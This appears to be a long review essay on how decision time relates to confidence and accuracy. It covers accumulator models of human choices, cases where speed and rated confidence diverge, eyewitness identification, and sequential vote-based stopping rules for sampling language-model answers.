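Van den Berg and colleagues used an anticorrelated race to explain how their participants chose a direction and a level of confidence with a single hand movement. The two accumulators have drifts of equal size and opposite sign. The researchers fixed the correlation at about −0.71, which corresponds to the accumulators sharing about half of their noise. This would happen if that half came from the dots.

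When one accumulator reaches the bound, the model converts the loser's total and the elapsed time into the log odds that the choice is right. If the log odds are above a fixed criterion, the participant reports high confidence. The researchers fitted four parameters for each person: the sensitivity to motion, the height of the bound, the average non-decision time and the criterion for high confidence.

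People wouldn't need to do this calculation explicitly. *Self-motion perception and sequential decision-making* (Jerjian, Harsch and Fetsch, 2023) suggests that the brain could learn, at least approximately, how accumulated evidence and elapsed time relate to the chance of being right.

Van den Berg and colleagues compared their model with two simpler rules that had the same number of parameters. A rule that used only the balance of evidence fitted worse for every participant, lowering the log likelihood by 63 to 1,180. A rule that used only decision time fitted much worse, lowering it by 2,301 to 3,749. In this model, decision time adds information to the balance of evidence but is a poor substitute for it. This is a problem for anyone judging another person's confidence from response time alone, because they cannot observe the losing alternative's total.

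Time helps explain why most of the participants were surer of their errors when the motion was stronger. If confidence depended only on the balance of evidence, they should have been less sure, because a wrong answer usually wins only narrowly against strong motion. In the full model, these errors are also faster, and their speed can raise confidence more than the narrow margin lowers it.

The model overestimated confidence at the lowest motion strength. It also used a constant bound, which the researchers acknowledge doesn't capture the average response time for errors. They therefore left those times out of the fit, except for displays with no net motion. This omission is notable because errors tend to be faster than correct answers at the same difficulty in a race where totals can fall. Bounds that fall with time could change this, but their fitting method didn't allow for such bounds.

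Jerjian and colleagues applied the same kind of race model in a pilot study of five people, who sat on a moving platform and judged whether they were heading to the left or right of straight ahead. They could use the movement of the platform, a moving cloud of dots or both, and they reported their choice and their confidence with a single eye movement. At each heading angle, confidence fell as response time increased, as in simulations of the model. In some trials, the platform and the dots indicated slightly different headings. Choices, response times and confidence then all shifted similarly as one source became more reliable than the other. This supports the idea that all three depend on the same evidence, but Jerjian and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and had not yet tested the race model against other models.

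### Evidence that arrives after the choice

People can also be more confident in quick answers without tracking time, if they keep accumulating evidence after they choose and base their confidence on the later total. Strong evidence leads to a quick choice and then takes the total well past the bound, while weak evidence leads to a slow choice and adds little afterward. Van den Berg and colleagues found signs of this late evidence when participants changed the direction of their hand in mid-movement, on 2.0 to 8.8 percent of trials. Participants revised their confidence more often than their choice. Motion from roughly the last 400 milliseconds before the hand moved came too late to affect the initial choice, but it tended to support that choice when people raised their confidence and to contradict it when they lowered it. In *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and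 insula drives confidence*, an anticorrelated race fitted 13 of 15 patients better when it included evidence from after the choice. On average, confidence in the fitted model depended on the accumulated evidence about 0.3 seconds after the choice. Late evidence probably affects confidence, but elapsed time could also affect it.

### Adding elapsed time to models with late evidence

Hellmann, Zehetleitner and Rausch (2024), in *Confidence Is Influenced by Evidence Accumulation Time in Dynamical Decision Models*, tested whether diffusion models with late evidence improve when confidence also depends directly on time. In their earlier comparison, race models fitted better when confidence took time into account, but still clearly worse than diffusion models with late evidence.

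Their most general model, dynaViTE, adds a second running total for visibility. This represents how clear the display is, apart from which answer it supports. For example, a person may notice that striped patches were on the screen for a long time without being sure which way the stripes ran. The model calculates

confidence variable = (w × evidence for the chosen answer + (1 − w) × visibility) / Tᵏ

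Here T is the total time spent accumulating evidence, before and after the choice, and w is the weight on evidence about the answer. The exponent k (which Hellmann and colleagues write as λ) sets how strongly time lowers confidence. Time has no direct effect when k = 0, and when k = 1 confidence depends on the average evidence per unit of time, which is an estimate of the drift rate.

They reanalyzed four published data sets. Sixteen people judged the orientation of striped patterns that were quickly covered by a checkerboard, 42 judged the direction of moving dots, 20 judged the tilt of faint patches, and six compared the lengths of lines under instructions to be either fast or accurate. The researchers fitted models with and without the effect of time to each person's data and compared them using the Bayesian information criterion, which favors models that fit well with few parameters.

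The table shows the average improvement from adding time. The Bayes factor measures how strongly the results favor a consistent improvement over none, with values below 1 favoring none.

| Task | People | Gain with visibility in the model | Bayes factor | Gain without visibility | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered stripes | 16 | 96 | 950 | 15 | 0.8 |
| Moving dots | 42 | 43 | 930 | 14 | 4.6 |
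| Faint patches | 20 | 39 | 2.0 | 18 | 0.5 |
| Line lengths | 6 | 1,366 | 3.7 | 947 | 4.6 |

The evidence for a direct effect of time is strong in the first two tasks, but only if the model also includes visibility. In the faint-patch task, the evidence is too weak to show whether time has a direct effect, and no single model was best for most people. The large average gains in the line task come from only six people, who varied widely. Hellmann and colleagues suggest that the effect of time may be hard to detect when a model leaves out visibility. They may be right, but their conclusion then depends on visibility, a second quantity that is not observed.

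Two other results support including time. Models without it predicted slow responses on high-confidence errors, but in the data these errors were fast. These errors made up fewer than 3 percent of trials in the first three tasks, so they have little effect on the overall fit, but they are the ones that someone using confidence as a safeguard would miss. In the covered-stripes task, the model with visibility but without time also attributed only 1 percent of the average response time to non-decision time, which is far too little for moving a joystick. Adding time raised the figure to 25 percent.

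Response time was only weakly related to confidence in the covered-stripes task, even though time's direct effect, as estimated by the model fits, was strongest there. A weak correlation is therefore poor evidence that people ignore time, because other influences on confidence can hide its effect.

People judge elapsed time imprecisely, so the researchers also ran simulations with a noisy internal clock. The predicted relation between difficulty and confidence changed little unless the clock was very noisy.

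### Turning left in front of an oncoming car

Dots and stripes provide evidence of roughly constant quality while they are on the screen, but traffic changes while a driver decides. In *How Sure is the Driver?* (Bontje and Zgonnikov, 2024), 17 people made left turns in a driving simulator. A truck blocked the view at each intersection, then moved away to reveal an oncoming car. The car was 70 or 90 meters away and would arrive in 5.5 or 6.5 seconds. Drivers pressed a button for "go" or "wait" as soon as they had decided. After the turn, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they had been when they pressed it.

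Response time and confidence had a correlation of −0.27 across all decisions, pooled over drivers. The relation was also negative in a regression that allowed for differences between drivers. For "go" decisions with the same initial gap, confidence was 0.74 points lower for each additional second of response time.

Drivers who went were more confident when the gap was larger, but they also took longer to decide. Bontje and Zgonnikov explain the longer times with a decision bound that falls as the gap closes, so a driver with a larger gap has time to gather more evidence. A slow "go" may therefore mean that the driver was unsure, or that there was plenty of time.

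They compared a diffusion model with an independent race in which confidence depended only on the losing accumulator. For each, they tried taking confidence from the evidence at the moment of choice and from the evidence one second later. The typical error in predicted confidence, on the five-point scale, was:

| Model | At the choice | One second later |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 0.403 | 0.107 |
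| Independent race | 0.258 | 0.274 |

The diffusion model that included evidence processed after the choice fitted best. Without this late evidence, the race model fitted better than the diffusion model, because a diffusion model that computes confidence at the moment of choice can use only the height of the bound. The race model can already use the losing alternative's evidence total to separate strong decisions from weak ones, which may be why late evidence didn't improve its fit.

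This only weakly supports late evidence as the explanation of drivers' confidence. Drivers gave their ratings after completing the turn, on average about three seconds after the car came into view for "go" decisions and six seconds for "wait" decisions. Although they had to rate their earlier confidence, they may not have been able to ignore how the turn had gone. There were also too few decisions to fit the models to each driver separately. Two distances, two arrival times and two decisions give only eight combinations, and each confidence model had four adjustable numbers for converting evidence into ratings.

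### What comparing models can settle

A model comparison can show whether adding a quantity such as elapsed time improves the predictions of a model that already includes other quantities. It can also identify the correct model if that model is among the candidates. Hellmann and colleagues checked this by generating artificial data from known models. Their method identified the correct model for 90 percent of the data sets from the model without time and 93 percent of those from the model with time.

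The ranking can change depending on which models are compared, though. In van den Berg and colleagues' study, a race model that used both time and the loser's total easily outperformed the simpler race models. But in the earlier comparison by Hellmann and colleagues, diffusion models with late evidence outperformed race models. In the driving study, whether a race or a diffusion model did better depended on whether the models included late evidence.

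Even if one model clearly outperforms the others, it may not reveal how people judge their confidence. Someone who sensed the average strength of the evidence directly could give the same ratings as someone who divided the total evidence by the elapsed time. Experiments that lengthen a decision from outside, such as the one with backward frames, are better suited to distinguishing these two processes.

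Models with different mechanisms often predict that slower answers are less confident because weak evidence can both slow a response and lower confidence. Weak evidence takes longer to reach a bound. It also leaves the losing alternative closer to the winner, adds less support for the choice after it is made, and makes a person more likely to answer differently next time, and any of these effects can lower confidence. Caziot and Mamassian, who argue that confidence is an estimate of whether one would give the same answer again, found that a balance-of-evidence race reproduced all the main effects in their data, including faster responses on confident trials. They conclude that the race works much like an estimate of self-consistency, at least when there are only two clearly defined options.

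Better tests change the conditions under which people stop. Jerjian and colleagues recommend fitting a model to one version of a task, such as one in which people answer when they are ready, then using some of the fitted values to predict behavior when the experimenter sets the time. This could help because the race to five votes and the rule that stops at a lead of three give the same confidence when both stop after seven samples, but very different confidence after nine.

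Brain recordings could provide another test. *A population representation of the confidence in a decision* describes simple two-way decisions in the brain as a race between two accumulation processes. If that is right, activity in the losing process should predict confidence even among decisions that took equally long.

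## When speed and rated confidence diverge in people

Weak evidence makes people both slower and less sure, so slower responses usually come with lower rated confidence. Psychologists call it a dissociation when two such measures stop varying together. This happens when something other than the strength of the evidence changes, such as how careful people are, what they stand to lose, or how much the evidence fluctuates. Neither measure is always the better guide to accuracy, because some of these changes weaken the link between response time and accuracy, some weaken the link between confidence and accuracy, and some distort both measures in the same direction.

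### Caution

People who raise their bound wait for more evidence, so they become slower and more accurate. In the drift-diffusion model with a drift of 1 and s = 1, moving the bound from 1 to 2 raises accuracy from 88 to 98 percent and lengthens the average decision from 0.76 to 1.93 time units. The table applies the earlier formula for confidence given time to both bounds, with h = s = 1.

| Decision time | Bound of 1 | Bound of 2 |
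|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

With either bound, confidence falls as the decision takes longer, but this relation reverses between the two stopping policies. A 3-second decision with the high bound warrants a confidence of 0.84, which is more than a 0.25-second decision with the low bound warrants. People can allow for this in their own decisions if they know how careful they are being, but an observer who knows only the response time can't.

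Mixing answers from different bounds can severely damage speed as a signal. When every question has a drift of 1, speed has an AUROC of 0.5 with either bound alone. If half of the answers come from each bound, the AUROC drops to about 0.36, so it would be better to trust the slower of two answers. This happens because the low bound produces 87 percent of the errors, and most of its answers are quick. Pooling a language model's answers across effort settings could cause the same problem.

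Desender, Vermeylen and Verguts (2022), in *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, directly manipulated how cautious people were. Thirty-two people judged the direction of moving dots, with 20 percent of the dots moving together on every trial. Before some blocks they were told to decide as accurately as possible, and before others, as fast as possible. After each choice, they rated their confidence on a six-point scale.

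When told to prioritize accuracy, people took 832 milliseconds on average, compared with 650 when told to prioritize speed. They were right more often (78.8 percent against 76.2 percent) and slightly more confident (4.65 against 4.55). Because the slower set of answers was more accurate, rated confidence was a better guide than speed to which set to trust.

The rise in confidence was small, and it may not all have come from extra evidence. When Desender and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model with late evidence, the bound was higher under the accuracy instruction and the drift rate was about the same, as expected if only caution had changed. But the fit also included a small upward shift in how people used the rating scale. Non-decision time was also 43 milliseconds longer, so by the model's estimate, people spent about a quarter of the extra time on something other than weighing evidence.

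### How caution distorts measures of self-knowledge

Researchers often want to know how well people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones, apart from how good they are at the task. A popular measure is the M-ratio, which is meta-d′ divided by d′. d′ measures how well a person's choices distinguish the two kinds of display, and meta-d′ measures, on the same scale, how well their confidence ratings distinguish right answers from wrong ones. An M-ratio of 1 means that the ratings use all the information that went into the choices.

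In the experiment by Desender and colleagues, the M-ratio, a measure of people's insight into their own performance, was 0.74 when they hurried and 0.51 when they took care. It was probably higher under time pressure because hurried mistakes are easier to notice, rather than because people had more insight. When the bound (the amount of evidence needed to answer) is low, a brief burst of noise can trigger a wrong answer, and the evidence that arrives just afterward tends to contradict it. Mistakes made with a high bound more often come from poor evidence, and a little more of the same evidence is less likely to expose them. The response times fit this account. Among the fastest third of each person's errors, an average of 30 came from the speed blocks and 14 from the accuracy blocks. Among the slowest third, the averages were 15 and 29.

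Desender and colleagues also analyzed four experiments in which the participants, 430 in total, got no instructions about speed. Across these experiments, people with higher fitted bounds had lower M-ratios, although one of the four did not show this on its own. Some apparent differences in self-knowledge between people may therefore be differences in caution. The evidence is correlational, though, so it might instead be that people who are good at catching their mistakes choose to be less careful.

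As an alternative, Desender and colleagues propose the v-ratio, which divides the drift rate after the choice by the drift rate before it. The v-ratio did not differ reliably between the speed and accuracy instructions, and it had no reliable overall relation to the bound in the other four experiments. But it depends on a model in which confidence comes only from the evidence total after the choice. They chose this model partly because of a drawback they see in the main alternative, which computes the chance of being right from evidence and elapsed time. When difficulty varies, that alternative can separate right answers from wrong ones by decision time alone. Yet the experiment with backward frames suggests that people do use elapsed time in this way, which the v-ratio does not measure separately.

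### The prospect of loss

A threat of losing money can lower people's confidence without making them less accurate. *Robust valence-induced biases on motor response and confidence in human reinforcement learning* (Ting, Palminteri and colleagues, 2020) reports six experiments with 18 people each. Participants chose repeatedly between two abstract symbols and learned by trial and error which one was better. In some pairs, the better symbol won a euro 75 percent of the time and the worse one 25 percent. In others, the better symbol lost a euro 25 percent of the time and the worse one 75 percent. After each choice, participants rated how likely they were to have picked the better symbol.

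People learned equally well from gains and losses, but in all six experiments they were less confident when they could lose, by about 4 to 9 points on a scale from 50 to 100 percent. In five of the experiments, a payment rule gave people a reason to report their true confidence, so the drop was probably more than a habit of sounding modest.

People were also slower when they could lose, by about 150 milliseconds in the first experiment and 115 in the second. The threat of loss may have only slowed their movements, and people may then have noticed their slowness and mistaken it for doubt. To test this, Ting and colleagues tried to remove the slowing in the next three experiments by showing the symbols one above the other for at least two seconds before people learned which key selected which symbol. The slowing shrank to 15, 13 and then 3 milliseconds, the last too small to distinguish from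 zero. In that fifth experiment, confidence was still about 7 points lower for losses. A sixth experiment returned to the original layout with a one-second limit, and people were again both slower and less confident when they could lose.

In the fifth experiment, response time matched accuracy more closely, since neither differed between gains and losses. In the other five, both response time and confidence suggested a decline in performance that had not occurred.

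The fifth experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because Ting and colleagues started timing only when the keys appeared. By then, people had been looking at the symbols for two to three seconds and had probably done most of their deciding. They may still have taken longer to decide when they could lose, without any effect on the measured response time.

The first two experiments help here because the timing began with the symbols. People were less confident about losses in both, even after adjustment for response time. Ting and colleagues also used the differences between all 108 people to estimate that someone whom the threat of loss did not slow at all would still be 5.6 points less confident about losses. The estimate is probably somewhat too high, because noise in the measurement of each person's slowing hides part of the relation between slowing and confidence. People whom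 the threat slowed more also lost more confidence, so Ting and colleagues call the two effects only partly separable.

In the fifth experiment, people were right 73 percent of the time, but their average confidence was 78 percent. Confidence was 7 points lower for losses than for gains, which implies averages of roughly 75 percent for losses and 82 percent for gains. The threat of loss made people's ratings better calibrated because it happened to offset their general overconfidence.

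### Standards carried over from another task

In *A robust confidence–accuracy dissociation via criterion attraction*, Rahnev (2021) produced a difference in confidence between two conditions with no difference in response time. Twenty-six people saw one tilted grating at a time and judged which of two overlapping groups it came from. Gratings in one group leaned left on average, and gratings in the other leaned right. In the narrow condition, the average tilt was 2.4 degrees from vertical, with a standard deviation of 6 degrees. In the wide condition, both numbers were three times as large. Tripling both leaves the difficulty unchanged, so the best possible accuracy is about 66 percent in each condition.

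People performed almost identically in the two conditions. Their sensitivity, d′, was 0.78 in the narrow condition and 0.79 in the wide one, and their average response times were 859 and 852 milliseconds. But their average confidence on a four-point scale was 2.43 in the narrow condition and 2.81 in the wide one, and 25 of the 26 people were more confident on average in the wide condition.

The same tilt should produce different confidence in the two conditions. If a grating leans 10 degrees to the right, the log odds that it came from the right-leaning group are 2 × 2.4 × 10 / 6² in the narrow condition, which gives a probability of 0.79. In the wide condition they are 2 × 7.2 × 10 / 18², which gives 0.61. To be equally sure, a person should need three times as much tilt in the wide condition, but people used about twice as much. Rahnev calls this criterion attraction, meaning that people's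 standards for the two tasks move closer together, so they require too much evidence in the narrow condition and too little in the wide one.

This happened even though Rahnev had fully explained both conditions, kept them in separate, labeled blocks and told people after every trial whether they were right. The gap was largest in the first ten trials after a switch, at 0.54 points, and was still 0.38 points in the last ten trials of a 50-trial block. Response time stayed closer to accuracy because the distortion arose when people turned the evidence into a rating. Confidence ratings from tasks that people do side by side may therefore be less comparable than they seem, even when they all come from the same person.

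### Time spent on the rating itself

Experimenters who ask for confidence after the choice can also time the rating. Several earlier studies found that people give high ratings faster than low ones. In some models, the explanation was late evidence, which would reach the bound for high confidence sooner.

Chen and Rahnev (2023), in *Confidence response times*, offer the simpler explanation that people are quickest to press the keys they press most often. They analyzed three data sets, with 201, 443 and 75 people, in which everyone used a four-point scale, and grouped people by their most frequent rating. In all four groups in all three data sets, people gave their most common rating fastest, whether it was high or low.

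People who mostly reported the lowest confidence were faster when they gave low ratings, and people who mostly reported the highest were faster when they gave high ones. In both groups, the pattern was stronger in people who used their favorite rating more often. When Chen and Rahnev analyzed everyone together, high ratings were faster in only one of the three data sets, where most people favored them. High ratings were slightly slower in another, and the third showed no reliable relation between confidence and speed. Earlier studies may have linked high confidence to faster responses because most of their participants were usually confident.

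The time spent on a rating is therefore a poor measure of how sure someone is. This is also a problem for the v-ratio, because Desender and colleagues assume that people use that time to gather late evidence. Practice could even affect response time in experiments where one movement reports both choice and confidence, because a person who nearly always reports high confidence will have made those movements more often. The average correlation in the Confidence Database avoids this problem because it leaves out such experiments.

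### When evidence makes people fast and sure but no more accurate

Speed and confidence can both mislead at the same time, so an answer that is quick and confident can give false reassurance. Zylberberg, Fetsch and Shadlen (2016), in *The influence of evidence volatility on choice, reaction time and confidence*, produced this situation by making moving dots more erratic. The share of dots that move together normally stays fixed during a trial, but in their volatile displays it varied randomly from frame to frame around the same average. Recordings from motion-sensitive areas of monkeys' brains confirmed that this mainly made the evidence more variable, with little effect on its average.

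In the drift-diffusion model, extra noise makes the running total reach a bound sooner. When the dots have no net direction, the average decision time is a²/s², so doubling the variance of the noise halves it. With a = h = 1 and a noise variance of 1, the average decision takes 1 time unit, and the correct confidence in an answer at that time is 0.76. Doubling the variance shortens the average to 0.5. A person who doesn't notice the extra noise will apply the old formula to the shorter time, and their confidence will rise to 0.79. It should fall to 0.67, because noisier evidence is less reliable.

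Three people and one monkey chose when to answer, and all four were faster with volatile displays, especially when the motion was weak. In a separate task, in which every display lasted 200 milliseconds, the same three people rated their confidence higher for volatile displays. A second monkey could decline to answer and take a smaller, certain reward. It did this less often when the motion was volatile, which suggests that it was more confident too. Accuracy did not change reliably for any individual in the task where they chose when to answer. When Zylberberg and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks, accuracy was slightly lower with volatile displays, even though answers were faster and confidence was higher.

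The displays contained enough information for people to correct for this. The researchers calculated that the average and variability of the motion could identify a volatile display 90 percent of the time. But the monkey's bets fitted much better with a model that converted evidence into confidence the same way for both kinds of display. In a model that allowed for gradual learning within a trial, the correction had only 1 percent of its full weight after a second of viewing.

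Zylberberg and colleagues doubt that this failure is general. They mixed the two kinds of display at random and never told the participants about them, and a person who expected volatile evidence might do better. The human participants also gave their speeded answers and confidence ratings in separate tasks, so the experiment doesn't show directly that the same answers were both faster and more confident.

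Aguilar-Lleyda and de Gardelle (2021), in *Confidence guides priority between forthcoming tasks*, looked for a similar effect with steady evidence. Twenty-nine people saw eight colored circles for 200 milliseconds and judged whether the average color was closer to red or to blue. In one condition, the circles were similar in color, but their average was close to the midpoint between red and blue. In the other, the circles varied more and their average was further from the midpoint. The researchers adjusted the averages for each person, aiming for 75 percent accuracy in both conditions.

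People answered faster when the circles were similar (0.71 seconds) than when the circles varied (0.92 seconds), and they were more confident (89.1 percent against 85.6 percent). Accuracy did not differ by a statistically significant amount, and Aguilar-Lleyda and de Gardelle conclude that they had separated confidence from performance.

The paper's figures leave room for doubt. In the trials with confidence ratings, people were right 82 percent of the time when the circles were similar and 79 percent when they varied. That 3-point gap is almost as large as the 3.5-point gap in confidence. Accuracy was also 2 or 3 points higher for similar circles in the two earlier parts of the experiment. With 29 people, the experiment can't rule out an accuracy difference large enough to justify the whole difference in confidence. The paper cites several earlier studies with similar displays that also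 found higher confidence for less variable evidence at matched accuracy. The effect may well be real, but this experiment adds only modest support.

In each block of the experiment, participants practiced both conditions and then chose which one to complete first. People who were more confident about the similar circles tended to start with them (a correlation of 0.53 across people). The difference in a person's response times between the two conditions did not predict that choice. Rated confidence therefore predicted people's choices better than response time did, though it may not have been the better predictor of accuracy.

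Low variability raised confidence in the color experiment but lowered it in Rahnev's, so variability does not affect confidence in a consistent direction. In the color experiment, the circles varied within each display, which made their average harder to see. Each of Rahnev's gratings had a single clear tilt, and the variation was only across trials. Rahnev also points out that many earlier manipulations that seemed to change only confidence had changed response time too, usually with faster answers in the more confident condition.

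### Eyewitness identification

When a witness picks a face out of a police lineup, often no one in the room knows whether the choice is right. The witness's speed and stated confidence could both help investigators judge it. *Decision time and confidence predict choosers' identification performance in photographic showups* gives the usual reasoning. A strong memory of the culprit will closely match the culprit's face in the lineup, which should make the choice accurate, confident and fast.

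In 2002 Dunning and Perretta proposed a 10 to 12 second rule, under which faster identifications are likely to be accurate and slower ones are not. In 2004 Weber and colleagues found that a fixed cut-off did not hold across conditions. *Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship* (Carlson, Lockamyeir and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Brewer and colleagues in which the time that best separated accurate from inaccurate identifications was 13 seconds when witnesses saw the lineup immediately and 36 seconds when they saw it after 15 minutes. An identification that took 20 seconds would therefore suggest inaccuracy if the lineup was immediate, but accuracy if it came after the delay. Witnesses also took longer when the lineup had more faces, presumably because they had more to look at.

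Carlson and colleagues compared speed and confidence in a pilot study and three experiments, with 456 students in all. In each of 36 to 40 rounds, a participant studied a face, spent a minute or two on another task and then tried to identify the person. Some participants saw a lineup, and others saw a showup, in which the witness sees only one person and says whether it is the culprit. The researchers sorted the identifications of suspects into three groups by confidence (up to 60 percent, 70 to 80 percent, and 90 to 100 percent) and three by speed. The table gives the accuracy of the least and most accurate groups for each measure.

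| Experiment | Participants | Range by confidence | Range by speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 52 | 61–95% | 78–93% |
| 1 | 136 | 64–96% | 78–91% |
| 2 | 93 | 66–93% | 74–86% |
| 3 | 175 | 69–93% | 76–79% |

Confidence separated accurate from inaccurate identifications better than speed did every time. In the third experiment, where participants had studied clear, blurry or grainy pictures, the difference between the speed groups was too small to be statistically reliable. The accuracy differences between groups depend partly on where the researchers drew the lines between them. But in the pilot and the first two experiments, the researchers also analyzed exact confidence ratings and response times, and confidence was again more strongly related to accuracy, though by a narrower margin in the second experiment.

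Neither measure worked as well when participants said the culprit was not there. In the first experiment, the accuracy of these rejections ranged from 77 to 92 percent across the confidence groups and only from 83 to 87 percent across the speed groups. Speed therefore helps little in deciding whether to believe a witness who clears a suspect.

A 10-second limit would have done badly in the first experiment because it would have counted more than half of the false identifications in every type of procedure as probably accurate. The median time for false identifications was longest in the fairer lineups, at 8.3 seconds. These participants had practice that real witnesses lack, which may have made them quicker, so practice may be another factor that can shift the right cut-off.

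Response speed also didn't reflect an improvement in memory. Participants who studied a face for five seconds instead of one identified it correctly more often but no faster. Carlson and colleagues had expected longer study to speed up the identifications.

Speed was still useful in combination with confidence. In the first two experiments, participants were most accurate when they were both fast and highly confident. When confidence was low, speed made no reliable difference in the first experiment, but fast identifications were more accurate in the second. In *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups*, Mickes, Amendola and colleagues (2026) tested 229 people in a laboratory study with live showups, where the witness sees the suspect in person. They also found that identifications were more likely to be correct when they were both fast and highly confident.

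Speed is harder to use outside the laboratory. As Carlson and colleagues point out, police may walk a suspect up to a witness or drive him past in a car, with no clear moment to start timing. Investigators can ask witnesses how confident they are, so most of the evidence from real cases concerns confidence. Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, revisit a study of Houston police lineups, which reported that confidence strongly predicted accuracy. Nobody knew for certain which suspects were guilty, so that conclusion came from fitting a signal detection model to the witnesses' choices. Wixted and Mickes compared the Houston results with those of a mock-crime experiment that followed similar procedures and had known culprits, and the two led to similar conclusions.

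The Houston study also estimated that 65 percent of the lineups contained an innocent suspect. Carlson and colleagues' laboratory accuracy figures give equal weight to lineups with and without the culprit, so they may not apply directly to police work. In their first experiment, the most confident identifications were 96 percent accurate, or odds of 24 to 1. If only 35 percent of suspects were guilty and witnesses otherwise behaved the same way, the odds would fall to about 13 to 1, or 93 percent. The same adjustment would lower the accuracy of the fastest identifications from 91 to about 84 percent.

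## What could count as decision time in a language model

Decision time could be the clock time between a question and a model's answer, but that depends heavily on factors unrelated to the question. The same 2,000-token trace takes 20 seconds on a machine that generates 100 tokens per second and 40 seconds on one that generates 50. A machine's speed also changes from one minute to the next when many users share it.

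The duration of a single pass through a standard model isn't a useful measure either. To choose the next token, the model sends the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B has 36 layers, and every token goes through all of them, whether it is part of an easy sum or a guess at an obscure date. A longer input takes more computation, but only because there is more text to process. If a model answers in one token without reasoning, the number of steps it takes can't vary with its confidence.

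A variable duration could come from repeating the process or from changes inside a single pass. The table lists four candidates.

| Candidate | What accumulates | What ends the process | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sampled answers | Votes for each answer | A stopping rule set by the user, or a cap on samples | Anyone who can ask the model the same question repeatedly |
| Reasoning length | Text that the model draws on for its next token | A marker the model generates to end its reasoning, or a token limit | Anyone who can see the trace or its token count |
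| Point at which the answer stops changing | Support for one final answer | Nothing, since the trace can continue | Anyone who can cut the trace short and ask for an answer, or read the answer's probability along the way |
| Layer at which the prediction settles | Revisions to the prediction of one token | Nothing, since the remaining layers run anyway | Anyone with access to the model's internal activity |

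### Sampling answers until a vote is decided

Sampling repeated answers is the closest match to the models of human decisions. In self-consistency, a common technique, a user samples many answers to one question, often 40 or 64, and takes the most common one. If the user instead stops sampling as soon as the vote is decided, each answer is a noisy piece of evidence and the number of samples is a decision time.

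Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs. For each move, their system samples answers until one has k more votes than any other. If there are only two candidate answers and each sample is right with probability p, the chance that the right answer wins is

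P(correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

This is the accuracy formula of the drift-diffusion model, with k as the bound and log(p/(1 − p)), the log odds of a single vote, replacing 2v/s². Harder questions also take longer, as expected. With a required lead of three votes, the vote takes an average of 4.8 samples when p is 0.8 and 8.1 when p is 0.6.

A small increase in the bound can make a large difference over a long task. With 20 disks the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, and a model that is right on 99 percent of moves would probably make a mistake within the first few hundred moves. Under the formula, the model has about a 34 percent chance of finishing without an error if the required lead is three, and about a 99 percent chance if it is four. These figures assume that errors are independent.

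In *ConSol*, Lee, Qi and colleagues (2025) applied a sequential test, published by the statistician Abraham Wald in 1945, to the two most common answers. The test compares the hypothesis that both answers are equally likely with the hypothesis that the leader is more likely by a stated amount. In their worked example, the leader gets 60 percent of the votes under the second hypothesis. Each vote for the leader multiplies the odds in favor of that hypothesis by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each vote for the runner-up multiplies them by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The log odds therefore rise by 0.18 or fall by 0.22 with each vote. Sampling stops when they reach an upper bound, where the leader wins, or a lower bound, where the test finds no dominant answer.

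The test used 64 to 89 percent fewer tokens than always taking 40 samples, across five combinations of model and benchmark. In four of them, accuracy stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the 40-sample result. In the fifth, it rose from 70 to 80 percent, but that benchmark has only 30 problems, so the gain is three problems. Lee and colleagues usually requested two or three answers at once, so clock time grew more slowly than the number of samples.

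They had to loosen the test to get these savings. In the experiments, they set the leader's share under the second hypothesis at 50.01 percent to detect very small differences. With conventional error rates of 5 and 10 percent, even a unanimous vote would then need more than 14,000 samples to reach the upper bound. They therefore accepted a very high risk of wrongly concluding that no answer dominates, which by Wald's formulas moves both bounds close to the starting point. They justify this by arguing that when no answer dominates, the most common one is usually less accurate, so more sampling is less worthwhile. This is a reasonable way to save money, but the result is closer to a tuned stopping rule than to a test with a known error rate.

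The leader can also change during the vote, whereas Wald's guarantee requires hypotheses fixed in advance. Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, solve this problem with a race in which every answer has its own accumulator. They describe each accumulator as the capital of a gambler who bets that the next sample will give that answer. The gambler starts with 1 unit when the answer first appears and bets at even odds. If the gambler always stakes half of the capital, each agreeing sample multiplies it by 1.5 and each disagreeing sample halves it. For a permitted error rate of 5 percent, the first answer to appear wins when its capital reaches 40, which takes ten agreements in a row. The second answer to appear needs 120 and the third needs 240, so that the total risk of error stays below 5 percent however many answers appear.

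In the actual method, a second model that scores the responses' quality helps set the stakes. Inaccurate scores slow the process but don't weaken the guarantee. With the best possible stakes and an error rate of 5 percent, the leading term of Singh and Chowdhury's formula gives about 8 samples if the model produces the answer 90 percent of the time, 23 at 75 percent and 149 at 60 percent. If no answer has a majority, the method will probably reach its sampling limit and fall back on an ordinary weighted vote. *CITE* (2026) offers a test that can certify an answer as the most common even when it has less than half the votes.

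The guarantee covers only whether the model gives the certified answer more than half of the time. Singh and Chowdhury point out that if a model is consistently wrong, its wrong answer will be certified quickly. Caziot and Mamassian found the same limitation in human confidence. A fast vote is good evidence that the model answers consistently, but it is evidence of correctness only to the extent that the model's most common answers tend to be right.

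The stopping rule also determines how much the number of samples can reveal, as in the comparison between a race to five votes and a lead of three. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) uses a rule that Aggarwal and colleagues proposed in 2023. The rule starts by treating every possible share for the leading answer as equally likely, updates these probabilities using the votes for the top two answers, and stops when the leader is sufficiently likely to have the larger true share. With a threshold of 95 percent, sampling can stop at 4 to 0, 6 to 1 or 8 to 2. The required lead therefore grows as sampling continues, whereas the bounds in some models of human decisions fall. At all three stopping points, the leader has a 96 to 97 percent chance of being truly ahead, so the number of samples reveals almost nothing more about how secure the lead is. Only votes that reach the sampling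 limit without a decision stand out as doubtful.

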